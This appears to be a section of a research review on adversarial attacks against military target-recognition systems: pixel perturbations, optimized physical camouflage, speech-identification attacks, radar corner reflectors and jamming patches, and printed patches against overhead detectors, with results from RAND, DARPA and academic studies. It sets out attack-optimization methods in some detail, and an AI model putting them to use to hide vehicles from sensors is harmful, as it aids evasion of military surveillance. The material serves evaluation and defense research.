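The standard model assumes access that adversaries usually lack. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research organization RAND, point out that changing pixels directly requires getting inside the defender's computer network. An intruder who got that far could also launch more destructive attacks. This makes the pixel attack less likely, although an intruder might still prefer it because operators would notice a system shutting down but might not notice a classifier missing vehicles.

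The bounded-perturbation model also lets the adversary alter every part of the image, including the sky and the ground hundreds of meters from the vehicle, while a crew can change only its own vehicle and the ground around it.

At the same time, the model rules out changes that a crew can make easily. Painting white stripes on a dark green truck can change some pixel values by half the full range, about 16 times the 8/255 limit. If the paint changes a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image by that much, the ℓ2 distance is nearly 9, against a usual limit of 0.5. Nets and radar reflectors also make large changes.

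A robust accuracy figure therefore doesn't bound the failure rate against camouflage from either side.

### The argument of Gilmer and colleagues

Gilmer, who led the two-sphere experiment, argued with his colleagues that research on defending classifiers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a particular security problem. They asked researchers to state what inputs the adversary can submit and to justify that assumption with a real system. They distinguished five levels of freedom an adversary may have in choosing inputs. Their own examples involve email spam, pirated broadcasts and stolen phones, and the table gives military counterparts.

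| What the adversary may submit | Military counterpart |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change nobody can notice | A faint pattern inserted into a camera's image stream |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | Nets and paint on a launcher that must stay where it is |
| Anything that looks real to a person | A launcher disguised as a civilian truck |
| Anything with the required content | Any working launcher, in any place and any disguise |
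| Anything at all | Any object or signal that sets off a false alarm |

The standard model comes closest to the first level. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attacker needed a change that nobody could notice. An attacker might benefit from subtlety but could usually succeed without it. The TNO pattern may be an exception, since operators might notice an obvious pattern across their video feed.

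Norms are a poor measure even for invisible changes. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change in any of the three norms.

The best-known example in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" is the stop sign. Researchers had computed subtle patterns that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, and described them as a threat to road safety. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Makers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because wind blows them down.

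They also describe an attack in which the adversary changes nothing and waits for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake. Defended classifiers are often more vulnerable to this. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, about thirteen times as many as the best ordinary model. For a military adversary with many vehicles, relying on the software to miss some of them takes little effort.

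Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and whether the same input fools several models. A gradient attack can reach an error from almost any image, even if such errors are extremely rare among random inputs. He suggested choosing a classifier for the conditions it will face, and thought that assuming an adversary is always present is as unrealistic as assuming there is never one.

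Both positions apply to target recognition. An adversary that can only wait for mistakes gains from a higher average-case failure rate, so a defense that raises this rate is harmful. Repeatable errors matter more against an adversary that can compute a disguise. Neither position justifies using an 8/255 perturbation limit to describe what an army can do.

Goodfellow and others proposed the bounded-perturbation model as a toy problem on which researchers could easily measure progress, hoping that its solutions would help with harder problems.

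### Whether robustness to small changes carries over

Gilmer and colleagues tested this hope on the best defense then known for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The defense used adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. The researchers changed the background without limit, leaving only the digit and the pixels next to it untouched. A person could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

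A second attack drew a straight line in a random direction across each image. It needed no knowledge of the model and caused an error within six tries half of the time.

The background attack used changes far larger than the defense was trained to resist, so a failure was likely, though a complete failure is still striking. Digits on a plain background are also very different from vehicles in a field. Even so, the experiment shows that a classifier can resist every known attack within the limit it was trained for and fail completely against a larger change that leaves the content readable.

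More recent tests support the same conclusion. *Auto-ART* ran attacks under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all defended against ℓ∞ changes. It reports that testing with the additional norms exposed worst-case failures that testing with a single norm had missed. These are still changes to pixel values, much closer to the training conditions than a painted truck is.

A guarantee under one norm implies a weaker one under another. A certificate for an ℓ2 distance R also covers any change of up to R/√n per value, where n is the number of values. For R = 1 on CIFAR-10, that limit is about 4.6 brightness steps per value. With the same R on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, it is less than one step. None of these conversions gives a useful guarantee against a large change to part of the image.

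### What a physical disguise must survive

Someone who computes a pattern and paints it on a vehicle can't control how it will appear on camera. The pattern's apparent size changes with distance, and fine details blur when the vehicle covers only a few pixels. The camera may be above the vehicle or to its side. Light, dust, rain and trees alter or cover part of the pattern, and the available paints may not match the computed colors.

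An adversary can include these conditions in the optimization. Instead of making the classifier's loss as high as possible on one image, the program raises the average loss over many simulated views:

maximize E[loss(t(x, pattern))]

Here t is a random viewing condition, such as a combination of distance, angle, brightness and blur, applied to an image x of the patterned vehicle. In each round, the program simulates a batch of views, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern.

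Suppose one pattern hides a truck in 98% of images taken from directly above and 5% of those taken from two other angles. A second pattern hides it in 60% of images from each of the three angles. If the angles are equally common, the first pattern works 36% of the time and the second 60%, so the program would choose the second, although the first does far better from above.

A similar method deals with colors. The program has a list of colors that the printer or paint shop can produce. For each color in the pattern, it computes a penalty by multiplying together the distances to all the colors on the list. The penalty is zero if the color is on the list and positive otherwise. The program subtracts this penalty from the score it is maximizing, so the pattern gradually moves toward colors on the list. On a gray scale with printable shades at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a shade of 0.3 has a penalty of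 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024.

The best-known result of optimizing over views is a 3D-printed turtle from 2018, which a computer vision program classified as a rifle. An adversary that uses this method has the same problem as a tester of classifiers, because its success rate is an average over simulated conditions and holds in the field only if the real conditions match. The defender chooses some of those conditions, such as the altitude and angle of its aircraft. In RAND's drone test, patches that almost completely defeated detectors on a computer were much less effective on a real vehicle.

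Crude methods avoid much of this problem. A thick net doesn't depend on exact colors or on details the camera must resolve, and it also hides a vehicle from people.

### Static and slow recordings against an optimized attack

RAND also compared an optimized attack with crude methods on speech instead of images. In the scenario, one side intercepts radio messages and uses software to identify the speaker. Zhang and colleagues altered Mandarin recordings of 100 people in four ways and tested an existing speaker-identification program on them.

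| Change to the recordings | Average identification accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimized noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording stores the sound level. Reducing it by 10% greatly lowered accuracy, although a human listener wouldn't notice the difference. The optimized attack, which requires full knowledge of the target model, did much less damage than the reduced sampling rate or the static.

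The comparison is unfair to the optimized attack because its designers built it to fool software that turns speech into text. It worked every time on that task in RAND's tests. In one case it made a program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", and people heard no difference in the recording. RAND used it against speaker identification partly because few ready-made transcription models were openly available. The drop from 82% to 70% is therefore a side effect of an attack on another task, and is weak evidence of how an attack designed against speaker identification would compare with static.

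The crude methods are also easier to counter. The defender could train its software on recordings with many sampling rates or convert all recordings to the lowest rate. Static, low volume and low sampling rates left clear statistical traces, while the optimized noise was much harder to detect. Static may therefore have a larger effect at first, while a well-aimed optimized attack may stay effective for longer.

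Optimized sound also has to survive transmission. When Zhang and colleagues sent recordings over a real radio, static made transcription fail even on the unaltered ones. This suggests that the attack wouldn't work over that radio, but also that it wouldn't be needed, since the static already prevents transcription. They mention a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs only query access to a model. It succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, usually in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. RAND concluded that attacks on audio software "could be approaching operational relevance."

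### The dispute over feasibility

RAND concluded that optimized attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, mainly because the adversary needs to know a lot about the classifier, has few practical ways to deliver the attack, and can often use simpler methods that are cheaper and more effective. It added that combining several sensors would reduce the risk further.

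The first reason is the weakest, because in RAND's test on small photographs, an attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything. RAND's physical tests support the second reason better, although they covered only a few models and patterns. RAND also left out decoys, which an adversary uses to cause false alarms.

The third reason doesn't make the classifier any more reliable. If static or a net works better than a computed pattern, the adversary will use it, and the worst-case failure rate will be at least as high as that simple method can make it. RAND was asking whether AI gives an adversary new ways to attack, but a commander who wants to know how many launchers the software will miss has to count the old ways too.

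RAND also expects defenders to adapt quickly. It compares the situation to the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio equipment and the faster side gained an advantage. It estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing a software update takes hours. It calls the time needed to notice the attack "highly variable" because it depends on luck and on how often people check the software's output. Noticing the attack could take longest, since a successful concealment attack leaves no alarm to check.

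DARPA also observes that laboratory success may not carry over to the battlefield, but it draws a more cautious conclusion. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers in most demonstrations controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings, so the results may not show how well the attacks would work in real operations. The fact that some laboratory attacks are impractical is weak evidence that no practical attack would work. Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER program, says researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause harm on the battlefield. RAND mostly tested one method against one sensor at a time, so its results don't show how well such combinations would work.

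SABER is meant to produce that evidence. DARPA announced it as a 24-month, four-stage program in which teams repeatedly attack existing autonomous ground and air systems in battlefield settings. According to DARPA, it focuses on systems the military could field within one to three years. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop physical, AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques for these tests, and said more contracts might follow. If the 24 months run from that award, the program will end in early 2028.

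## Attacks on radar target recognition

A crew can repaint a truck to confuse a camera, but ordinary paint does almost nothing to a radar image. To change a radar classifier's input, an adversary has to change the radio echoes, for example with metal reflectors or a transmitter. Researchers have simulated many such attacks, and several fooled the classifier most of the time. Nobody appears to have published a test of one against a real radar.

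### How a radar image forms

SAR sends out radio pulses as it moves past a scene and records the echoes. An echo from an object at distance r returns after 2r/c, where c is the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. The smallest difference in distance the radar can resolve is c/(2B), where B is the range of frequencies in each pulse. When B is 591 megahertz, that is about 25 centimeters.

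A radar can't use delay to separate two objects at the same distance. But as the radar moves, its distance to each object changes differently, and so does the phase of each echo (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). A computer uses these changes to combine the echoes as if a single antenna as long as the flight path had received them. The resolution along the path is λ/(4 sin(φ/2)), where λ is the wavelength and φ is the angle through which the radar's view turns. For a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters and an angle of 2.9°, that is about 31 centimeters. An aircraft 5 kilometers from the scene covers this angle by flying about 250 meters.

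Each pixel in a radar image shows the strength of the echo from one small patch of ground. Smooth surfaces such as roads reflect the pulse away from the radar and look dark. Grass scatters some of the pulse back and appears as a gray background called clutter. A vehicle casts a dark shadow on the side away from the radar, because the pulse doesn't reach the ground there.

A flat metal plate returns a strong echo only if it faces the radar squarely. Three plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, form a trihedral corner reflector, which returns a strong echo from many directions. Each bounce reverses one of the three components of the wave's direction, so after three bounces the wave heads straight back to the radar. Vehicles also have many right angles, which is one reason they look bright on radar. According to Zhang and colleagues at RAND, a reflector one foot wide can be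 bright enough to obscure nearby objects.

Paints of different colors reflect visible light differently, but visible light has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimeter. A 3-centimeter radio wave passes through a thin coat of ordinary paint and reflects from the metal underneath, so a striped truck and a plain one look the same on radar. Radar-absorbing paint exists, but RAND considers it too costly to be likely on ground vehicles.

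### The MSTAR vehicles and their backgrounds

Most research in this field uses MSTAR, a public dataset from a 1990s program of DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It contains images of ten types of vehicle, including two tanks, four armored troop or scout vehicles, a self-propelled gun and a bulldozer. Each image is 128 pixels square with the vehicle near the center. The images cover each vehicle from all sides, in steps of about one degree.

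In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17°, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks, and test it on images taken at 15°. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists a version with 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports 99.1% accuracy on the standard test, and five networks trained for *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) scored between 98.8% and 99.7% on a different split of the images. But the standard test images show only ten individual vehicles, all of which also appear in the training data. Like consecutive video frames, these images provide much less evidence than their number suggests, and a high score on them reveals little about how well a network would recognize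 a different T-72. Some researchers split the images at random, which makes the test easier still because, as Shaya warns, near-duplicate views of one vehicle then end up in both the training and test sets.

The networks also use the background. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. He repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. The table shows accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

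| What the images show | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and background | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A network can score highly using the vehicle alone, but networks trained on whole images also use the background. According to Shaya, an earlier study found that removing the clutter cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as masking the vehicle did. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, attribute this reliance on background partly to the data, because MSTAR's training and test images have similar clutter textures and similar contrast between vehicle and ground. Pretraining on more radar images didn't help, as SARATR-X,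 which was pretrained on about 180,000, still scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle removed.

In the ATRNet-STAR test, the network's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on new ones without any attack. The test is severe, since the training images came from only two simple scenes. In new scenes the background causes errors, and removing the background improves accuracy. An adversary might therefore greatly reduce accuracy just by parking vehicles somewhere unlike the training scenes.

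Accuracy also falls when the viewing angle differs from those in the training data. When Shaya tested networks at a depression angle 15° from the nearest training angle, accuracy averaged 57%, compared with 83–89% for networks trained at a single angle and tested at that same angle. At a gap of 45°, accuracy averaged 26%. In one experiment, the training data covered 30 of the 40 vehicle types at the test angle, and the other ten only at an angle 45° away. The network misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30. Such errors may be convincing, because a user would see a definite answer with no sign that training data were missing.

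### Altering the finished image

The simplest attacks change the pixel values directly. They assume the adversary knows the network completely and can alter the image after the radar has produced it, when the viewing angle is already fixed. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran eight existing attacks of this kind against eight networks trained on MSTAR. On average, the attacks turned 70–74% of correct answers into errors.

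Their own attack bends the image. It lays a grid of nine control points over the image, one in the center and eight around it, and moves them in the direction that increases the network's loss. The pixels between the points shift smoothly. The attack is meant to exploit the network's reliance on background, so the central point, which covers the vehicle, can move only slightly, while the others can move further.

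The bending attack succeeded 78.62% of the time on average. Against a network trained to resist pixel attacks, it succeeded 62.95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the best of the other attacks. Adversarial training therefore protected less against bending than against the pixel changes it was designed for. Researchers found a similar weakness when they altered the backgrounds of handwritten digits.

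The researchers describe the warped images as hard to notice, but only in comparison with other attacks. On a standard similarity scale, where identical images score 1, theirs scored 0.57 and the others between 0.44 and 0.56. They acknowledge that physically warping a radar image would be challenging, and suggest that deceptive jamming might one day do it.

*Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024) describes work from 2020 that added noise to the recorded echoes before the computer formed the image. This is closer to a physical attack than altering the finished image, but the adversary would still need access to the radar's data.

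### Perturbations that a metal object could produce

Peng and colleagues limited the adversary to changes that an object on the ground might cause. They used a standard model that describes each scatterer, a point or edge that returns an echo, with seven numbers. These give its strength, position, length and orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and angle. Certain values correspond to simple shapes such as a sphere, a cylinder or a corner.

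The attack starts with 100 random sets of scatterers, placed on the vehicle or in its shadow. A program calculates how each set would appear in the image and adjusts the scatterers' parameters for up to 90 rounds to increase the network's loss. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest part of the vehicle. The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 images that all eight of their networks had classified correctly. On average, one scatterer caused errors on 53.7% of these images, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%.

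These figures are for an adversary who has full knowledge of the network. The success rate was far lower when the researchers computed three scatterers against one network and tried them on the others. Scatterers computed against VGG11 fooled the other seven networks 33.0% of the time on average. The adversary must also know the exact image the radar will take, because the program chooses new scatterers for each one.

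Lemeire and colleagues point out that an object in the radar shadow returns no echo, so some of the scatterers the attack adds couldn't exist. The simulation also adds brightness values, which Peng and colleagues treat as equivalent to adding echoes because the imaging calculation is linear. But echoes are waves, so two echoes of strength 0.5 can combine to give anything from 0 to 1, depending on their phases, while adding their brightness always gives 1.

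Other researchers simulated attacks more realistically. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) places a few false objects near the vehicle. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) calls earlier scatterer attacks "pseudo physics" because they ignore the imaging process. It changes how strongly the surfaces of a 3D model reflect and scatter radio waves, then runs the model through a radar simulator. To carry out this attack, an adversary would have to change the vehicle's surface materials. Lemeire and colleagues note that the data on material properties needed for this simulator are scarce.

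### RAND's reflector test

RAND researchers tested whether reflectors would hide vehicles from a detector, which has to find vehicles in a larger scene as well as identify them. They trained a detector called RetinaNet on a version of MSTAR with the vehicle images pasted onto wider radar backgrounds, then added the simulated echo of a one-foot corner reflector to the images.

| Test | Detector's mAP |
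|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at the center of the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors at the center of the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

This attack requires no knowledge of the network and assumes only that each reflector faces the radar, so a better-planned attack could do more damage. Zhang and colleagues tried to find the best positions for three reflectors. An existing search method got stuck, so they tested every position on a few images and found that the reflectors worked best when concentrated near a single vehicle.

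The recovery after retraining helps the defender, but it applies to a reflector in the middle of the vehicle, and the researchers didn't report what happens if the adversary then moves it. They also simulated the reflector for a Ku-band radar, which uses a shorter wavelength than the X-band radar that recorded MSTAR, so its brightness may not match the images. Because mAP combines missed vehicles, false alarms and misidentified vehicles, we can't tell from the fall to 32% how many vehicles went undetected.

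### Reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

A reflector works only within about 90° of heading, and most earlier attacks assumed that the adversary knew where the radar would be. Lemeire and colleagues designed SAIPAS for an adversary who knows the network and the radar's technical specifications but not where the radar will be.

SAIPAS uses four corner reflectors, each 30 centimeters on a side, facing directions 90° apart so that one always faces the radar. That leaves 13 numbers to choose: the heading of the first reflector, and two coordinates and a tilt for each of the four. The program takes images of the vehicle from all around, about 10° apart, and calculates the echo that each reflector would add to each image, including waves that bounce between its plates. It then searches for the 13 numbers that maximize the average loss over all the images. Researchers use a similar method to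 compute painted patterns that have to work from many viewpoints.

The researchers tested the reflectors on AConvNet, a network designed for radar images that scored 99.6% without them. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified once the reflectors were added.

| Reflectors | What the adversary knows about the angle | How it places them | Fooling rate |
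|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing | At random, 90° apart in heading | 7.4% |
| 3 | Nothing | Optimized | 40.7% |
| 4 | Nothing | Optimized | 69.1% |
| 8 | Nothing | Optimized | 82.2% |
| 1 | To within 45° | Optimized | 47.3% |
| 1 | Exactly | Optimized | Up to 99.2% |

The random arrangement puts the same amount of metal near the vehicle as the optimized one and covers the same directions, but it harms recognition about a ninth as much. The optimized reflectors therefore exploit something in the network rather than just cluttering the image. RAND's random reflectors also did little harm, but they could land anywhere in the scene and may seldom have been near a vehicle.

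The 99.2% figure is the least realistic because the researchers tested the reflector on the same image they had used to place it. Even the 69.1% depends on favorable conditions. All the MSTAR images of a vehicle type in this experiment show one vehicle in one place, so the adversary in effect had radar images of its own vehicle on the ground where it would be hiding. Lemeire and colleagues warn that if the vehicle moves, the crew would have to readjust the reflectors. The best positions might also block a turret or a sensor.

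Reflectors computed against AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Reflectors computed against the other networks generally worked less well on networks they weren't designed for. An adversary that doesn't have the real model might therefore do well or badly depending on its choice of surrogate.

The classifier in these tests has to choose one of ten vehicle types and can't answer "nothing of interest", so it counts as fooled if it labels a BTR-60 troop carrier as a BTR-70. That error would matter little to a commander who plans to strike either one, whereas labeling a tank as a bulldozer could save the tank. The fooling rate counts both errors equally, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would miss a target.

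### Jamming signals that dim the target

An adversary can also use a jammer, which transmits radio signals that the radar records along with the real echoes. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, computed a pattern for a jammer that would make ships look dimmer.

Most adversarial patches replace part of an image, which leaves an obvious square on a radar picture. The attenuation patch is instead subtracted from the pixels over the ship, and its average strength is a fixed fraction of the ship's brightness. The search for the patch averages over randomly cropped, rotated and brightened images, as it does for a painted pattern.

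The adversary knows the detector, YOLOv5-M, completely. It also knows where the ship will appear in the image and how large it will be, because the researchers placed the patch using the dataset's labels. On 100 test images, the patch lowered mAP from 97.9% to 37.2%. The share of ships missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image. The best earlier patch lowered mAP only to 64.0%, but the researchers placed the earlier patches at random, so part of the difference probably comes from placement.

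This is the only attack described here with a reported miss rate, and it is among the hardest to carry out. The researchers envision using jamming for a physical attack, but they experimented only in software, where they could subtract brightness directly. A jammer can only add a wave, which has to arrive almost exactly out of step with the ship's own echoes to dim the ship. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, a jammer that repeats the pulses it receives would turn cancellation into reinforcement by moving less than a centimeter toward the radar.

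### Evidence from real radars

The vehicle and ship images in these studies are real radar measurements, but the researchers added the attacks in software. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. RAND reviewed the field in 2022 and found only digital attacks on MSTAR networks.

The SAIPAS simulation calculates a reflector's echo with a method that builds on a model that agrees closely with measurements, but the combination of reflector, vehicle, ground and radar remains untested. Lemeire and colleagues left out waves that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. They also ignored that the vehicle could block the radar's view of a reflector, which probably makes the attack look more effective than it would be. Real flights deviate from the planned path, and real ground is uneven.

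A field test would be cheap compared with most weapons tests. Testers could fly a SAR over a few vehicles with no reflectors, with reflectors at random positions and with reflectors at computed positions, and compare the miss rates at a fixed threshold. The random positions would show whether extra misses came from the computed placement or just from the added metal.

### Whether reflectors give the vehicle away

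Zhang and colleagues object that a reflector is a poor way to hide, because it produces a bright spot that simple software can find without AI. The spot might lead the defender to send a camera or ask an analyst to look. They conclude that using AI in radar systems doesn't appear to add weaknesses an enemy would exploit in practice.

The objection is strongest in open country, where a row of bright points would be unusual, and weaker in a port or a town, where buildings and machinery produce many such points. It also depends on someone checking places where the classifier raised no alarm or gave a harmless label. Lemeire and colleagues add that people find radar images hard to read, so attacks on these images can be less subtle.

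The SAIPAS comparison also counts against RAND's conclusion, because the gap between random and computed reflectors suggests that the network itself adds a weakness, at least in simulation. Retraining could reduce that weakness. Peng and colleagues found that training on images with computed scatterers improved a network's accuracy under such attacks by more than 40% on average, while training on ordinary pixel attacks barely helped against them.

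Some transmitters can store a radar's pulses and send back altered copies, adding false objects or noise anywhere in the image. These can deceive analysts as well as software, so RAND sees no reason for an adversary to limit itself to patterns that fool only AI. That is a good argument against using the attenuation patch, but such jamming still counts toward the worst-case failure rate, as do nets and static.

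Unlike a reflector, a jammer emits a signal that the defender may be able to locate, and according to RAND it must also track the radar very accurately. A satellite is easier to track than an aircraft because it follows a predictable orbit, while an aircraft can change course. A predictable orbit also helps an adversary who uses reflectors, because it reveals the viewing angle in advance. A defender who varies the direction of its flights would make both methods harder.

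## Attacks on overhead-imagery and infrared target recognition

An adversary can change a camera image more easily than a radar image, because a printer can produce almost any pattern of colors. Several teams have put printed patterns on real vehicles and filmed them from above, with conflicting results. One team sharply lowered a detector's confidence in cars filmed from 40 and 60 meters up, while another found no frame in which its patterns worked. Infrared cameras record heat instead of color, so an adversary needs materials that change how a target radiates. Researchers who tested such materials in 2026 reported high success rates, but they tested them on people, not vehicles.

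### What a printed patch does to a detector

A detector such as YOLOv3 gives each of thousands of candidate boxes in an image an objectness score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. It reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. To hide a vehicle, a patch has to lower the score of every candidate box over it below that threshold. The network computes each score from a wide area of the image, so a patch can affect these scores while covering only part of the vehicle.

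To make a patch, a program starts with random colors and pastes the patch onto vehicles in hundreds of images. It runs the detector, finds the highest objectness score and changes the patch's colors to lower that score. Like other programs that design physical disguises, it simulates varied views and penalizes unprintable colors. It also penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels.

Before TNO made the faint pattern for infrared video of vehicles, its researchers tested patches on aircraft. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images and ran the YOLOv2 detector on 850 test images. They measured average precision, which is mAP for a single class. They treated the detector's own detections on the unaltered images as ground truth, so its score without patches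 was 100% by definition.

A patch covering 1% of the box around each aircraft cut average precision to 37.8%. Random noise of the same size cut it only to 94.0%, so nearly all of the drop came from the patch's pattern. A patch covering 4% of the box cut average precision to 5.6%, but noise of that size also cut it considerably, to 52.3%. The large patch was much less effective beside the aircraft than on top of it, cutting average precision only to 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise placed there. A less colorful version of the small patch was also much weaker, which is a drawback for an army that wants its patches to blend in with ordinary camouflage.

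Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to work about as well, but they did not print one.

### Pixels, angle and light

When the camera is twice as far from a patch, the patch fills a quarter as many pixels. In satellite images with 30 centimeters to a pixel, a patch 1.2 meters wide on a car roof covers about 4 by 4 pixels. If the patch's pattern was computed on a grid of 160 by 160 pixels, those 16 pixels can show only its average colors. The car is only about 15 pixels long, but a detector trained on satellite images has learned to recognize cars at that size.

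The angle matters because a flat patch on a roof looks shorter from the side. To a camera at an angle e above the horizon, the patch appears sin(e) times its true length, so at 30° it looks half as long. In one scenario RAND considered, the aircraft flies at 25,000 feet and watches from 250 kilometers away, so the camera looks down at less than 2° and a roof patch appears less than about 3% of its true length.

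Light matters too, because glare from a bright sun can wash out part of the pattern.

### RAND's Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues at RAND used patches to attack three versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They had further trained each version on a different set of overhead images. The sets were xView (satellite images with 60 object classes), Cars Overhead With Context (aerial images of cars at 15 centimeters per pixel), and drone images of a Humvee in the desert. The team computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors.

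*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The table shows its digital results for the larger of two patch sizes. Recall here is the share of real objects covered by any of the detector's top 100 boxes per image, averaged over several standards for how closely a box must fit.

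| Extra training | mAP, no patch | mAP, random patch | mAP, computed patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Aerial images of cars | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Drone images of a Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

RAND's summary of these results, that detection rates fell to nearly zero, describes only the car detector well. The satellite detector hardly worked before the attack. The Humvee detector still put a box around almost as many Humvees as before, but its mAP collapsed because the patch created false boxes that outranked the real ones. The attack program raised the detector's overall training loss, which increases with false alarms as well as misses, so the patches acted partly as decoys.

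For the physical test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, while a drone filmed 22 video sequences, most from 400 feet (about 120 meters) and the rest from lower. The sun was bright and the Jeep raised dust. The team fixed patches printed on 4-foot-square paper to the roof and laid others on the ground. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, so the team checked whether they drew any box around the Jeep. Without a patch, all three did so in most frames, though the satellite detector often labeled it a building.

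Zhang and colleagues report that at about 100 feet the patches prevented the detectors from boxing the Jeep correctly, for example by making one detector detect two objects instead of one. Above roughly that altitude, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues, however, report that they could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. The two groups may have used different standards. Hartnett and colleagues looked for false boxes on the patch or a missing Jeep. A Jeep split into two boxes would meet only Zhang and colleagues' looser standard, and it would still raise an alarm.

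To find where the attack failed, the team tested the patches in other conditions. Phone photographs taken close to the printed patches still produced false boxes, and so did a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage. The team concluded that scale was the most likely cause of the failure. In a satellite image with 30-centimeter pixels, a patch of 160 by 160 pixels represents a square 48 meters on a side, but the team had printed it 1.2 meters wide, one-fortieth of that width. In a separate digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size stopped the attack. A defender could resize its images that way with very little computation.

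Zhang and colleagues inferred that an adversary would need patches the size of football fields, which would rule out moving vehicles, but that size follows largely from how they built the patches. An adversary would compute the pattern for the size at which the camera will see it. In all but one case, the team also left out the random resizing that normally prepares a patch for different distances. The exception covered sizes from half to double, a small range compared with a factor of 40, and did no better.

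### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 meters

For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) photographed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters. For each place, they computed patches against a YOLOv3 car detector to which they had full access, scaling the patches to the size they would appear in the images. One design was a sheet 1.19 by 0.84 meters for the car's roof, no larger than RAND's. The other used three strips, each 3.2 meters long and 20 centimeters wide, laid around the car so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle.

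In the example images, two cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without patches, and 0.315 and 0.396 with patches on their roofs. The score of a car in the street fell from 0.914 to 0.288 with the strips around it. A detection threshold of 0.5 would miss all three, but lowering it to 0.3 would recover the two with roof patches. These are selected examples, so they don't give a miss rate.

The results show that 100 feet is not a general limit for printed patches, but they depended on an adversary who had hundreds of photographs of the same place, taken from the same height as the defender's camera. An army could collect such photographs of its own depot more easily than of a road it will use next week, and it would have to guess the drone's altitude. The detector was also mediocre, with a mAP of 0.50 on its own test images.

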